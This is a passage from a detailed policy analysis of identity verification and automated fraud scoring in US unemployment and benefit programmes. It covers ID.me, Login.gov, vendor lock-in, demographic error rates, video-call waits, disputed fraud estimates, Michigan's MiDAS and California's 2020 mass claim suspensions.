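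Socure checked its first unemployment claimants in August 2025, almost five years after ID.me arrived and about two years after the competition. By June 2026 it was the first check for everyone applying online for unemployment, disability or family leave benefits (EDD, 2026). California no longer depended on ID.me alone, but kept it as the second step for people Socure could not verify, with staff making the final decision. ID.me's old contract was due to expire in June 2025, so EDD must have extended or replaced it.

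EDD also still named Thomson Reuters as a partner in *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification* (2026), more than five years after the emergency purchase. EDD credited the company's software with preventing 5,526 fraudulent unemployment claims worth $19.3 million in the first nine months of 2024. The department's own search for several claims from one address stopped 31,115 claims worth $153.5 million in that period. These totals suggest that EDD would keep a substantial defence if it ended the contract. They don't show which method works better, because the two look for different things and one may stop claims before the other checks them.

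### The IRS and Login.gov

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, said in 2022 that it would move away from ID.me, but it did not. The IRS had announced a contract with the company in November 2021, and privacy groups and others objected to the face matching. In February 2022, ID.me let its government clients drop that requirement and allow people to prove their identity to a human agent instead.

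It kept using ID.me instead. In January 2026 it awarded the company a contract worth more than $1 billion without competition, according to Bracken (2026), in *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire*. The IRS says taxpayers can now choose between ID.me and Login.gov, a government service. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren dispute how free this choice is, because the agency still tells people they need ID.me for most accounts. In late October 2026 the Treasury made ID.me compulsory on TreasuryDirect, the only website where people can buy and redeem US savings bonds.

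The main public alternative is Login.gov, run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs shared services for the federal government. More than 180 million people use it across 54 agencies and states, and they can prove their identity at some post offices if the online check fails. Arkansas and Hawaii have used it for unemployment claims, according to *ID Verification*, a brief by the workers' rights group NELP.

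The IRS had reasons to hesitate about Login.gov. Charles Rettig, who led the agency when it hired ID.me and so had his own decision to defend, wrote in 2024 that Login.gov had "failed to meet" federal standards for digital identity and security. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, who had no such stake, also raised security concerns that year. The senators say that Login.gov now meets the federal standard for remote identity checks. If they are right, the technical case for renewing ID.me's contract without competition is much weaker.

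The White House has since tried to make Login.gov the standard. In a memo of 31 August 2026, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, White House budget director Vought (2026) complained that agencies needlessly recheck the same people and often pay vendors for facts the government may already hold. Agencies have one year to add Login.gov to their most heavily used services, and the whole rollout will take two years, according to *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* (Kimery, 2026). *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (Robles, 2026) reports that agencies may still offer commercial services beside it, so the order does not force the IRS to end its contract.

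Login.gov depends on private companies too. Xcelerate and Socure supply identity checks under an arrangement worth $163 million (Kimery, 2026, *Xcelerate and Socure take $163M Login.gov identity proofing work into mobile IDs*), and LexisNexis has a separate order (Quinn, 2026, *LexisNexis Receives GSA Login.gov Call Order*). But the government runs the accounts, so GSA should be able to replace one of these suppliers without asking 180 million people to register somewhere else. The drawback is that a fault in Login.gov could shut people out of many agencies at once.

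ID.me has competitors. California found four companies to compete for its contract, Illinois used Experian, and Oklahoma used IDEMIA. The opinion article *Identity Crisis* (Kuttner, 2026) therefore overstates ID.me's market position by calling it a "for-profit monopoly company". The federal and New York contracts look more like a monopoly because officials did not invite other bids.

### Good performance or lock-in

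Vendors reply that agencies renew because the product works. ID.me told Bracken that it has "consistently outperformed alternatives" in customer service, ease of use and fighting fraud. In New York, the company said its partnership had greatly reduced the number of PUA claims by deterring fraud. A long contract does not prove lock-in, because an agency with a reliable supplier has no good reason to pay for a replacement just to show that it can.

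But claims also fall when honest people give up. New York's comptroller's office told Heilweil that, without performance data, it was hard to tell fraudsters who had been deterred from genuine applicants who had been discouraged by the process. An agency can separate the two groups by having staff establish the identities of a random sample of people who failed or abandoned the check. ID.me said it studies how often its staff wrongly identify fraud, but did not share the rates.

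A trial with two suppliers would also help. The agency would send claimants to one or the other at random, then compare how many eligible people each approved, how long they waited, how many impostors got through and what each approval cost. California's plan to start with 10 per cent could have provided such a comparison if EDD had chosen those people at random. The figures EDD has published don't provide one, because they cover a quick initial check for Socure but the whole process for ID.me. It reports that Socure verifies over 80 per cent of people within seconds, while 87 per cent of those who started ID.me's process in 2024 eventually passed.

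The reasons officials record when they renew a contract also help show whether the agency is locked in. If performance drove the decision, the agency should have its own measurements and be able to say how the price compares with a rival's. If the agency is locked in, officials are more likely to cite the time and risk of switching. By this test, New York looks locked in, at least up to 2023, because it extended the contract without competition and without tracking how well the service worked. The IRS is harder to judge from outside, and the answer depends largely on whether its officials compared ID.me with the current version of Login.gov before the January 2026 award.

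### Contract terms that preserve an exit

**The end date should leave time for a competition.** Both Illinois contracts had early end dates but allowed the arrangement to last up to ten years. Deloitte's contract also left the renewal price open, which would have put Illinois in a weak position if it had needed more time. An emergency contract should allow one short extension at a fixed price and require a competition before anything longer. California took about two years to go from its competition to the first claimants using the new system, so an agency with a one-year contract should start preparing the competition soon after launch and will probably still need the extension.

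Pondera's contract with Illinois is a good model for getting data back in a usable form. The company had to give the state a copy of all the state's data on request, store the data in an open format or provide a way to extract it, and wipe its own copies when the contract ended. An agency should ask for a copy while the contract is running, to find out whether its staff can read it. The copy should include past scores, flags and thresholds, because a claimant who appeals later may need to know why the system stopped a payment. Illinois owned the documents that Pondera wrote for it, but not any changes to the software, which belonged to Pondera.

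Besides inspecting invoices, auditors need to run test claims, see individual scores and compare those scores with what investigators later found. If companies or agencies object that this information would help criminals, they should give auditors confidential access rather than refuse it. California law lets EDD leave details of its fraud methods out of public reports. The contract should also let the agency reject a system after launch if such a test reveals serious errors, even if officials missed the original deadline for objecting, which may be only two days in an emergency.

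**A second supplier** is the most expensive term, because the agency has to connect and maintain two products. A small state may find it cheaper to share a service such as Login.gov. The backup also has to handle real claims before the agency needs it. In California, ID.me now sees only people whom Socure could not verify, so its results there are little evidence of how well it would handle all claimants. An agency that sends each supplier a random share of ordinary claims learns whether both work and can compare them at the next renewal.

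## Checking identity online

A thief who files an unemployment claim in someone else's name usually has the right name, date of birth and Social Security number. One told USA Today that he bought stolen identities for $2 each and got paid on about one claim in six. Taylor (2024), ID.me's senior director of fraud, repeated this story to Congress in *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Support American Workers and Businesses*. He distinguished validation, which establishes that a set of details belongs to a real person, from verification, which establishes that the applicant is that person. Agencies had confused the two, but a database lookup can do only validation.

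Officials used to check people's identity at a counter by comparing their face with their driving licence. In 2020 many offices closed, and the comparison moved to the applicant's phone, a process called remote identity proofing.

### The federal assurance levels

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes the main American rules for identity proofing in its 800-63 series. Federal agencies must follow them. The rules are optional for states, although the Labor Department encourages states to comply.

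The current rules on proofing, by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, split the work into three stages. Resolution picks out one person from everyone the service covers. Validation checks that the person's documents are genuine and their details accurate. Verification checks that the applicant is the person to whom the documents belong. The rules then set three identity assurance levels (IALs):

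- IAL1 checks details against reliable records and gives some assurance that they belong to the applicant. It is meant to stop automated mass enrolment.
- IAL2 requires more evidence and a stricter link between the evidence and the applicant. It also guards against stolen documents and simple forgeries.
- IAL3 requires a session on site with a trained agent, who collects a biometric such as a face image or fingerprint.

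ID.me sold states identity checks at Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2). Under the 2017 version of the rules, someone verifying their identity online on their own needed one "strong" piece of evidence, such as a driving licence or passport, and two "fair" ones, such as records of a bank or phone account. The rules also called for comparing the applicant with the photograph on the strongest document.

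The 2025 revision offers three routes to IAL2. One still uses automated face matching, and another uses digital evidence, such as a mobile driving licence. The third uses no automated biometrics and relies on a confirmation code or on a person who compares the applicant with the photograph. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025), a set of slides on the changes, also lists new defences against deepfakes, including checks for software that feeds a forged video to the service in place of the camera's picture.

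Providers must now have a procedure for people who cannot meet the normal requirements. The previous draft would have required them to support "trusted referees", staff specially trained for these cases, but the final version only recommends it. A provider could therefore comply while offering a weaker fallback than ID.me's 2020 video calls.

### Who drops out at each step

In 2021 about 15 per cent of American adults had no smartphone and 23 per cent had no desktop or laptop computer. These figures appear in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), which summarises a congressional investigation of ID.me. The shares are probably higher among people who have just lost a low-paid job. Some of them share a relative's phone or use a library computer, which makes a long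 identity check harder to finish.

In a **record lookup**, the service searches financial and telephone records for the applicant's details. In a letter to the investigators, ID.me (2022) cited a federal estimate that 26 million Americans, disproportionately Black and Hispanic, had no credit history. Another 19 million had a thin or outdated one. The company also named young adults, people living abroad and people who had recently changed their names. A recent move can also leave the address on a licence different from the one on file.

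ID.me used these figures to argue against an older method, in which applicants answer questions drawn from their credit files. Criminals could buy the answers, and the method could not verify people without a credit file. Ten state agencies still used it in late 2022. ID.me's criticism is sound, but its own self-service route also searched financial records, so some people without credit files had to wait for a video call.

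In one type of online check, the applicant photographs an identity document and software checks whether it looks genuine. Some states refuse expired documents, although an expired driver's license still identifies its holder. The National Employment Law Project's *Identity Verification* (2023) describes one worker whose birth certificate was rejected for having "too many folds to be real". Another worker's certificate was rejected because it was handwritten, as all certificates in that state were when the worker was born. These examples come from advocates and do not show how often such rejections happen.

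In the selfie check, software compares a new photograph of the applicant with the one on the document and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. ID.me bought its face-matching models first from Amazon and later from Paravision. In a second letter, ID.me (2022) told the investigators that it had no access to general data about the models' error rates. Its own two analyses found no statistically significant link between skin tone and failure in the self-service process.

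**Device signals.** Fraud checks also cover the device and contact details used in an application. A suspicious internet address, or one postal address on many claims, can reveal a gang filing in bulk. NIST now recommends that providers check how long someone has had a device or account, and whether their phone number has recently moved to a new SIM card. These checks could also flag legitimate applicants who live in a shelter, share a computer or have just bought a prepaid phone, but nobody has published a count of how many.

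ID.me also compared each selfie with those of its existing users to find people applying under several names. This flagged about 8 people in 10,000, and a human reviewer looked at each case.

People who fail the automated steps can show their documents to an ID.me employee by video. The company says only an employee could make the final decision to refuse someone, so a mismatched face alone never led to a refusal. It also says the video option has verified more than 4.3 million people who would probably have failed older checks. Software errors therefore usually made eligible applicants wait, and the harm depended on how long the wait was and whether they could sit through it.

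### A controlled test of five products

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) is the best controlled test of demographic differences. University researchers and GSA, which runs Login.gov, recruited 3,991 people across the United States. Each person used their own phone to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. NIST also tests face matching, but on existing images, so its results leave out poor lighting, confusing instructions and unreadable documents.

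The researchers measured how often each product, identified by a code name, rejected genuine people. To judge whether a group fared differently, they repeatedly drew random samples from their own participants and recorded the largest gap that chance produced in any group. They used those gaps to set a margin around each product's overall rate, and called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside that margin.

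| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range treated as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
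| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

The choice of product mattered more than any demographic difference the study could detect. An agency that bought Hedgehog would have rejected five times as many genuine people as one that bought Marmot, and even the best product rejected one in ten.

"Equitable" is a weak finding here because the margins are wide. Marmot could have rejected 7 per cent of one group and 14 per cent of another and still passed. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, and three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for that group. ID.me's internal analyses call for the same caution, because failing to find a significant difference does not rule one out.

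The real rates could be higher, because the results leave out people who quit before trying all five products and who may have been less comfortable with the technology. They could also be lower, because a real applicant who fails can often try again, whereas participants never learned whether they had passed. The study does not separate document failures from face-matching failures, so it cannot show that face matching caused Dingo's disparity. It also did not measure how many impostors each product let through, so a product that rejected very few genuine people could have done so by accepting almost everyone.

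Fatima and colleagues defend remote checks despite these error rates because visiting an office is less convenient and checking only names and numbers makes fraud easier. These are good reasons to offer a remote check as one route to benefits, but with a 10 per cent failure rate, the agency also needs another route ready on the first day.

### What ID.me's pass rates leave out

ID.me's figure of 10 to 15 per cent of people needing a video call is ambiguous. The House investigators described it as a share of users, but ID.me wrote in its letter that 85 to 90 per cent of users "who verify their identity" did so through self-service. As worded, that percentage excludes everyone who never managed to verify their identity.

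In Massachusetts, 48,461 people started the check between March and mid-September 2021, according to *MA DUA Public Records Request Response Memo* (Schwartzberg, 2021). Of these, 30,536 passed on their own and 5,298 passed by video. Video calls produced 15 per cent of the successes, at the top of ID.me's usual range, but 37 per cent of those who started did not pass on their own. The state sent ID.me only claimants whose claims it had blocked, so they probably included more impostors than an ordinary group of claimants would.

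ID.me reported that it had verified 86.8 to 90.9 per cent of "legitimate" claimants in Massachusetts. It counted 3,523 people as unsuccessful after subtracting suspected and estimated fraud. Another 9,104 people, or 19 per cent of those who started, were neither verified nor counted as unsuccessful, and the company apparently attributed most of them to fraud. If some were eligible people who gave up, the true pass rate was lower.

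In Oregon, the company's pass rate also left out people who quit. A weekly status report by ID.me (2021) gives a "true pass rate" of 66.7 to 70 per cent for people who had started at least eight days earlier. The higher number matches 220 people verified out of 314, which excludes 39 people who had abandoned the process and whom ID.me did not consider fraudulent. Including them lowers the rate to 62 per cent. The group was small, but leaving out such people would raise the rate in a larger group too. ID.me assured Oregon officials that "no legitimate users are ever blocked from verifying", because anyone who failed could join a video call, but its statistics treated people who could not wait for that call as having chosen not to proceed.

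### Waiting for a video call

In April 2021, the average wait for a video call was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states for which ID.me gave investigators figures. It was nearly ten hours in North Dakota, nearly six in Washington, and four hours and 41 minutes in California. The committees also found that ID.me had stopped letting people book appointments because these were "hindering efficiency". Without an appointment, applicants had to keep a device and an internet connection free while they waited.

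ID.me's table of wait times understates the problem. It counts only the time between a user uploading the last necessary document and an employee answering. The averages also exclude people who left the queue, because they never reached an employee.

ID.me said it regretted the waits but called them "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud", according to Insurance Journal. According to Notes on the Crises' *ID.ME Says There Has Been Massive Unemployment Benefits Fraud*, its chief executive, Blake Hall, blamed states for sending months of claims at once. The table partly supports both points. By July 2021 the average wait was five minutes or less in every state listed. But Californians had waited more than two hours on average in November 2020 and more than four in January 2021, and the average returned to two hours in January 2022. A state shares the blame if it sends its whole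 backlog to a supplier without asking how many calls the supplier can answer.

The committees praised New Jersey, where people waited only six minutes in April 2021, and noted that the state had also hired a company to check identities in person. They were wrong to call this wait much shorter than any other state's, because the same table gives Mississippi an average of one minute. In-person checks may well have helped New Jersey, but other states also had short waits, perhaps because they sent fewer people.

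The committees also accused ID.me of misleading the IRS, which was considering a contract. At a meeting in April 2021, the company told IRS officials that waits were "about 2 hours as of today". Average waits that month were much longer in most states. The statement may still have been true, since one day can differ from a month's average, but it gave the IRS a poor idea of what applicants had faced that month.

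### Checks before the application

What happens to people who fail an identity check depends partly on when the check takes place. In late 2022, Sorrell reviewed public information on the 53 agencies that run unemployment insurance in the states and territories (*Authentication and Identity Proofing Requirements in Unemployment Insurance Applications*, 2023). Thirty agencies required applicants to take active steps to prove their identity, and ten of those required it before a person could begin an application. Seven of the states that required everyone to use ID.me put the check at this early stage.

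By summer 2024, the number of agencies that checked identity before the application had risen to 14, according to the *2024 Edition* (2024) from the Digital Benefits Network, the Georgetown University group that published Sorrell's count. Applicants also had more alternatives. Twenty agencies appeared to offer a choice of methods, and 17 accepted documents in person.

An identity check before the application stops claims made with stolen identities from entering the system and saves staff from processing them. But if an eligible person fails that check, the agency may have no claim to hold, deny or review. The person does not appear in the agency's denial statistics and may lose benefits for the weeks spent trying to get in. The National Employment Law Project recommends letting people finish the application while the identity check is pending, and holding payment until they pass. This gives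 the agency nearly the same protection against theft, though it has to store more false applications.

Some states let people apply another way. California EDD tells people who cannot verify their identity online through ID.me to apply by phone, fax or post. The Georgetown researchers did not submit applications, so they could not see how many other states let someone continue after failing the identity check.

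Federal guidance requires states to offer a non-digital option. This became more important when the Labor Department upgraded the Login.gov service it offers to states from IAL1 to IAL2. People could previously go directly to a post office, but now they must first create an online account and pass a check of some of their details. Mack therefore told states in *Announcement of Enhancements to Identity Verification Services and Funding Opportunity* that the post office route no longer counts as non-digital and that they must provide a separate non-digital option. The department had signed up 22 states to the earlier service, and all of them now have to make the change.

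### How much fraud the checks stopped

In June 2021 Hall said America had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims, perhaps half of all the money paid. ID.me was selling a remedy for that fraud, so the House investigators repeatedly asked how he had arrived at the number. According to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the company never supplied a method.

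ID.me instead supplied a list of sources, which included public statements by officials, estimates by analysts who worked for states, and its own observation that claims fell sharply when states introduced identity checks. The specific estimates it cited all came after Hall's statement, and all were below $400 billion. Arizona's was about $4.4 billion, Michigan's about $8.5 billion and California's $20 billion. The largest, $357 billion from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, relied partly on ID.me's figure.

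ID.me also cited the Labor Department's inspector general, who had estimated at least $163 billion in improper payments. The company pointed out that the rate behind this estimate left out PUA, where fraud was probably worse. But improper payments include honest mistakes, and the gap between $163 billion and $400 billion is too large to explain with an unspecified allowance for PUA.

According to The Tax Adviser, the company replied that it was too early to call its estimate baseless while audits continued, and Hall denied using the claim to promote his business. In 2024 Taylor repeated the $400 billion figure. He based it on what ID.me had seen across 27 states and on conversations with experts and law enforcement, but showed no calculation. By then GAO had published its range of $100 billion to $135 billion, so ID.me's figure was three to four times as high. The committees' comparison is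 also out of date. They compared the $400 billion with the $45.7 billion in potential fraud identified by the inspector general, which is less than half the low end of GAO's later range.

Taylor also told Congress that states had credited ID.me with helping to prevent $273 billion in fraud. That would equal about 30 per cent of all the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. He cited announcements from six states, including one from Arizona for more than $75 billion, about 17 times the state's estimate of what it had paid on fraudulent claims.

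Losses prevented can exceed losses paid, because criminals may file far more claims than they collect on. But any estimate of losses prevented depends on how much each blocked claim would have paid, for how many weeks, and whether another check would have caught it. If a gang files ten claims and would have collected on two, counting all ten at full value makes the estimated saving five times too large. Taylor's testimony did not explain how the states had accounted for this.

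The checks almost certainly stopped a lot of theft. Someone with only a stolen Social Security number cannot easily produce a matching licence and face, and in ID.me's first state trial, in Florida, only about 26 per cent of the claimants asked to verify themselves tried. The amount saved is unknown because claims also fell for other reasons. Some honest people gave up, others never saw the request, and Congress tightened the PUA rules in December 2020, while states were still adding the checks.

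### A funnel for one million applicants

Suppose one million eligible people start an online identity check and 12 per cent fail the automated step, which sends 120,000 to a video call. If a quarter of those give up, 30,000 lose access to benefits. The other 90,000 pass, assuming everyone who reaches the video call is approved. The quarter is hypothetical because the released records do not show what share of eligible people give up.

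If the average wait were four hours, as in April 2021, the 90,000 who stayed would wait a total of 360,000 hours. At $198 a week, the minimum PUA payment in Illinois, the 30,000 who left would together lose about $5.9 million for each week without benefits.

| Share giving up (hypothetical) | Eligible people lost if 12% fail | Eligible people lost if 25% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,000 | 25,000 |
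| 25% | 30,000 | 62,500 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 125,000 |

The last column uses 25 per cent, the share who needed help from ID.me's staff in New York. That group may have included impostors, so the figure is a high assumption for eligible people alone.

Even the 12 per cent column may be too low. If the figure means 12 per cent of successful checks, as ID.me's letter suggests, it excludes people who gave up. In that case, if a quarter of those who failed the automated step gave up, about 154,000 people must have failed it, and 38,000 of them never completed the check. Neither reading of the figure counts people who never started because they had no suitable device.

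Fraud can still justify the check. In Illinois in mid-2020, a single false PUA claim could pay out about $13,600 at once, so stopping 10,000 of them would save $136 million. But the agency can get that saving without losing 30,000 eligible people. Many of them give up because of the queue, which the agency can shorten by hiring more video agents, taking bookings and accepting documents at a local office. If these steps cut the share giving up from 25 to 10 per cent, 18,000 more eligible people would get through without making the check any easier for impostors to pass.

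### Figures that agencies did not collect

An agency cannot put real numbers into this funnel without knowing how many eligible people failed the identity check or gave up. The totals ID.me gave Massachusetts and Oregon do not show this, because the company estimated how many of the people who did not get through were fraudulent, and nobody followed up a sample to check. California and New York did not have the figures either.

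The released state figures also lack any breakdown by race, age, disability or language, so an agency cannot tell whether the disparities in Fatima and colleagues' test occurred among its own claimants. The figures do not show how many people left the video queue, how long they had waited, or how many later proved their identity by another route. The states also did not report how many impostors passed.

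NIST's 2025 revision recommends that services track pass and failure rates, confirmed fraud, complaints and how long people take to finish. The Labor Department had gone further for unemployment insurance. In January 2025, *National Identity (ID) Verification Offering (NIDVO)* (Rodríguez, 2025) instructed states using the department's identity service to report every person they referred to the service, so that the department could assess "the effectiveness and equity" of the checks. States would have had to link each person's record to the results from Login.gov or the post office. But in April 2025 the department told states that they no longer had to send the data.

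## Scoring claims for fraud

A fraud score can cover any claim at any time, including one the state has been paying for months, and the claimant may never know about it. An identity check, by contrast, usually happens once, and the claimant takes part in it. Someone who has proved their identity can still get a high fraud score.

### How a score stops a payment

The software looks for details that several claims share, such as a home address, email address, bank account or device. A gang that files hundreds of claims has to collect the money somewhere, so its claims often have details in common. The software also checks each claim against outside records to find claimants who are dead, in prison or apparently living in another state. Each suspicious match or mismatch produces an alert, and the score combines the alerts.

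California used a product that Thomson Reuters built from Pondera's software and sells under several names. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asks the Federal Trade Commission to act against the company, so it argues one side, but its description of the scoring comes from a 2021 design document for food assistance in Washington, D.C. Scores there ran from 0 to 100 and depended on the number and seriousness of alerts on a person and others in the household. People who are short of money have ordinary reasons to travel 25 miles or more to a big-box store, or to check their benefit card balance 12 times in a year, but either could set off an alert.

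In a simplified example, an agency gives a claim 40 points if its bank account appears on another claim, 30 if its address appears on five or more, and 20 if its details conflict with outside records. The agency acts on any claim that scores 60 or more. A thief who uses one account and one address for thirty stolen names scores at least 70 on each claim. Two brothers who rent rooms in a crowded house and share a bank account also score at least 70. Raising the threshold to 80 clears the brothers, but it also clears every false claim whose stolen details match the records.

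The agency also chooses what happens to a claim that scores above the threshold. It can send the claim to an investigator while payments continue, ask the claimant for documents by a deadline, or stop payments immediately. The D.C. design document describes alerts as conditions that "warrant further review", which justifies examining a claim but not yet stopping payment. According to EPIC, Thomson Reuters advertised the product to benefit agencies on the same web page where it told customers not to use it as a factor in deciding eligibility for government benefits.

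### Why records of past fraud are unreliable

An agency needs past cases to choose its alerts and points. Investigators can write rules from experience, or the agency can train a model to find patterns in claims it has labelled fraudulent. Either way, the score will repeat mistakes in those labels.

Few claims get a full investigation, and investigators mostly check the ones that existing rules flag. Fraud that the rules miss stays in the data as a legitimate claim. If the old rules mainly flagged crowded addresses, the records will contain a lot of fraud there, and a new model trained on those records will learn to flag the same addresses.

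Agencies also confuse fraud with other problems. EPIC says that Pondera's contract with Iowa's unemployment agency treated an improper payment as fraud even without other signs of fraud. In a 2018 Iowa case, the agency approved a man who had lost his job, reversed itself when his former employer objected, flagged him for fraud and demanded the money back. After he appealed, it again found him eligible. A model trained on his file would have learned something different depending on which month's data it used.

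The labels were especially poor during the pandemic. GAO's *Data Indicate Substantial Levels of Fraud during the Pandemic* (2022) concluded that no measure or estimate of unemployment fraud was complete and reliable. Some of the uncertainty came from unresolved claims, which states often had to label without knowing who had filed them.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had already shown how badly automated accusations could go wrong. From 2013 to 2015 it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Ho and colleagues report a 93 per cent error rate for the system's nearly 40,000 accusations. That rate comes from the state's later review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made without human involvement.

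MiDAS took wages from employers' quarterly reports and often spread them evenly across the weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned all their money in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have worked while claiming. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer in time, the system could automatically record a finding of fraud.

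Michigan's first mistake was a bad assumption about earnings, which a test on a few hundred old claims would probably have revealed. Its second was to treat people who did not respond as guilty, which let the first mistake go uncorrected. Michigan's error rate had been public for several years when California suspended its claims. California also relied on people answering an online message, though it did not copy Michigan's calculation of earnings.

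### California freezes cards and suspends claims

In September 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards on suspicion of fraud. The freeze locked money people had already received, whereas EDD's usual identity check held only future payments.

EDD had no plan to unfreeze legitimate claimants' cards, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021). It was also slow to acknowledge its part in the freeze and did not fully know which accounts were frozen. The auditor told the department to get a complete list from the bank and start releasing legitimate accounts by March 2021. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2022) listed that recommendation as fully implemented.

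The same audit criticised EDD for letting too much fraud through. From March to December 2020, the department paid $10.4 billion on claims that it later thought might be fraudulent. It paid about $1 billion of this after staff misunderstood a safeguard against paying people with unconfirmed identities and so removed it. EDD also paid an estimated $810 million on claims filed in prisoners' names. These losses help explain why the department acted so abruptly in December.

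That month, EDD had the Thomson Reuters tool review nearly 10 million pandemic claims. The tool flagged 1.1 million, and EDD stopped payment on them without telling the claimants first, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). News reports at the time counted 1.4 million suspended claims. The other 300,000 or so apparently raised questions about eligibility, not identity. CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* reported that EDD had by then disqualified nearly 2 million more claims it considered potentially fraudulent.

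The 1.1 million claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, which until then had checked only new claimants in California. EDD extended the deadline from 10 days to 30 because of long waits at ID.me, according to KHSU's *Up to one million unemployment claims could face disqualification, EDD says* (2021). The state put the instructions in their online unemployment accounts.

Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives most of the results that EDD announced on 18 February 2021. ABC10 adds that 558,000 people had started the check, so we can estimate how many opened the message and went no further.

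| Position in mid-February 2021 | People | Share of the 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Proved their identity | 409,000 | 37% |
| Never opened the message | 454,000 | 41% |
| Opened it but did not start the check | About 88,000 | 8% |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 | 1% |
| Gave up or could not prove their identity | 71,000 | 6% |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 | 6% |

EDD had therefore identified known or suspected fraud in only 6 per cent of the claims. In a letter to a legislator that week, EDD (2021) gave a slightly higher count of people cleared: 415,848 of the 635,040 who had opened the instructions. About two-thirds of those who opened them had already shown that the flag was wrong, at least about their identity.

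The number of legitimate claims kept growing, and by early 2022 it had reached at least 600,000, more than half of all flagged claims. The Legislative Analyst's Office says the people who filed them went several weeks without benefits while getting their payments restored.

### The arithmetic of a false alarm

If at least 600,000 of the 1.1 million flagged claims were legitimate, at most 500,000 flags, or 45 per cent, were correct. EPIC treats roughly this figure as the tool's accuracy rate. But accuracy usually means the share of all claims that a tool classifies correctly, including those it does not flag, and by that measure the same tool can have a very high accuracy rate.

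Suppose the state reviewed exactly 10 million claims and 10 per cent of them were fraudulent. This is a reasonable guess, because the $10.4 billion in suspect payments was about 9 per cent of the $111 billion that EDD paid in benefits over the period. But the auditor was counting dollars and not claims, and the suspect payments included people who had not confirmed their identities. With that assumption, and counting every unconfirmed flag as correct, the results look like this:

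| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Legitimate claims | 600,000 | 8,400,000 | 9,000,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate claims that the tool flags. Here it is 600,000 out of 9 million, or 6.7 per cent. Because there are nine legitimate claims for every fraudulent one, even this low rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. The tool also misses half of the fraudulent claims. It classifies 8.9 million claims correctly, so its accuracy is 89 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for software that never flagged a claim.

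This is the most favourable reading of the flags, because some of the 500,000 unconfirmed claims were probably legitimate. The amount of fraud is also uncertain. In early 2021 EDD thought that 10 to 27 per cent of benefits paid might be fraudulent. If 27 per cent of claims were fraudulent, the false positive rate would be 8.2 per cent, and the tool would have caught less than a fifth of the fraud.

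A tool that works tolerably during a fraud wave performs much worse when the wave ends. In the next table, the tool always catches half of all fraud and wrongly flags 6.7 per cent of legitimate claims, and only the fraud rate changes.

| Share of 10 million claims that are fraudulent | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000,000 | 533,000 | 65% |
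| 10% | 500,000 | 600,000 | 45% |
| 5% | 250,000 | 633,000 | 28% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 660,000 | 7% |

The bottom row is relevant to ordinary unemployment insurance in California, where the Legislative Analyst's Office thinks fraud probably affects less than 1 per cent of claims. In that setting, about 13 of every 14 people the tool flagged would be honest. An agency therefore needs to retest its threshold when a temporary programme such as Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) closes, even if the software has not changed.

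EDD could have discovered the problem before stopping payments by checking a random sample of 1,000 flagged claims, enough to estimate the share of legitimate ones to within about three percentage points. Some people in the sample would not have responded, as happened in the real suspension, but staff could have followed up with 1,000 people or their employers much more easily than with a million. Even a rough estimate would have shown that a flag was too weak a reason to cut off someone's income without warning.

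### Why silence is not fraud

A thief has good reason to ignore a request for a face scan, so a person who does not respond is more likely to be an impostor than one who does. But honest people can also have many reasons not to respond. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that many claimants had already used up their benefits, and so had little reason to answer. Others may have given up after failing to send EDD their documents. EDD had also put the message in an account that existed only for claiming benefits, which someone who had gone back to work might have stopped checking.

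California's later figures confirm that many people who had not responded were honest. In mid-February 2021, about 691,000 of the 1.1 million had not proved their identity. At least 191,000 of them, or 28 per cent, must have been legitimate for the number of legitimate claimants to reach 600,000. Labelling all 691,000 as fraudulent in February would have given a model at least 191,000 mislabelled examples to learn from.

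Counting claimants who don't respond as fraudulent also distorts estimates of how much money the state lost. EDD estimated $1.3 billion in fraud in the regular state programme, out of $35 billion paid, but included claimants who had not confirmed their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that the amount might be as low as $100 million, based on the 2020 strike team report. That estimate may be too low, because the strike team counted only confirmed impostors. The estimates differ thirteenfold largely because nobody knew how many of the claimants who never responded were impostors.

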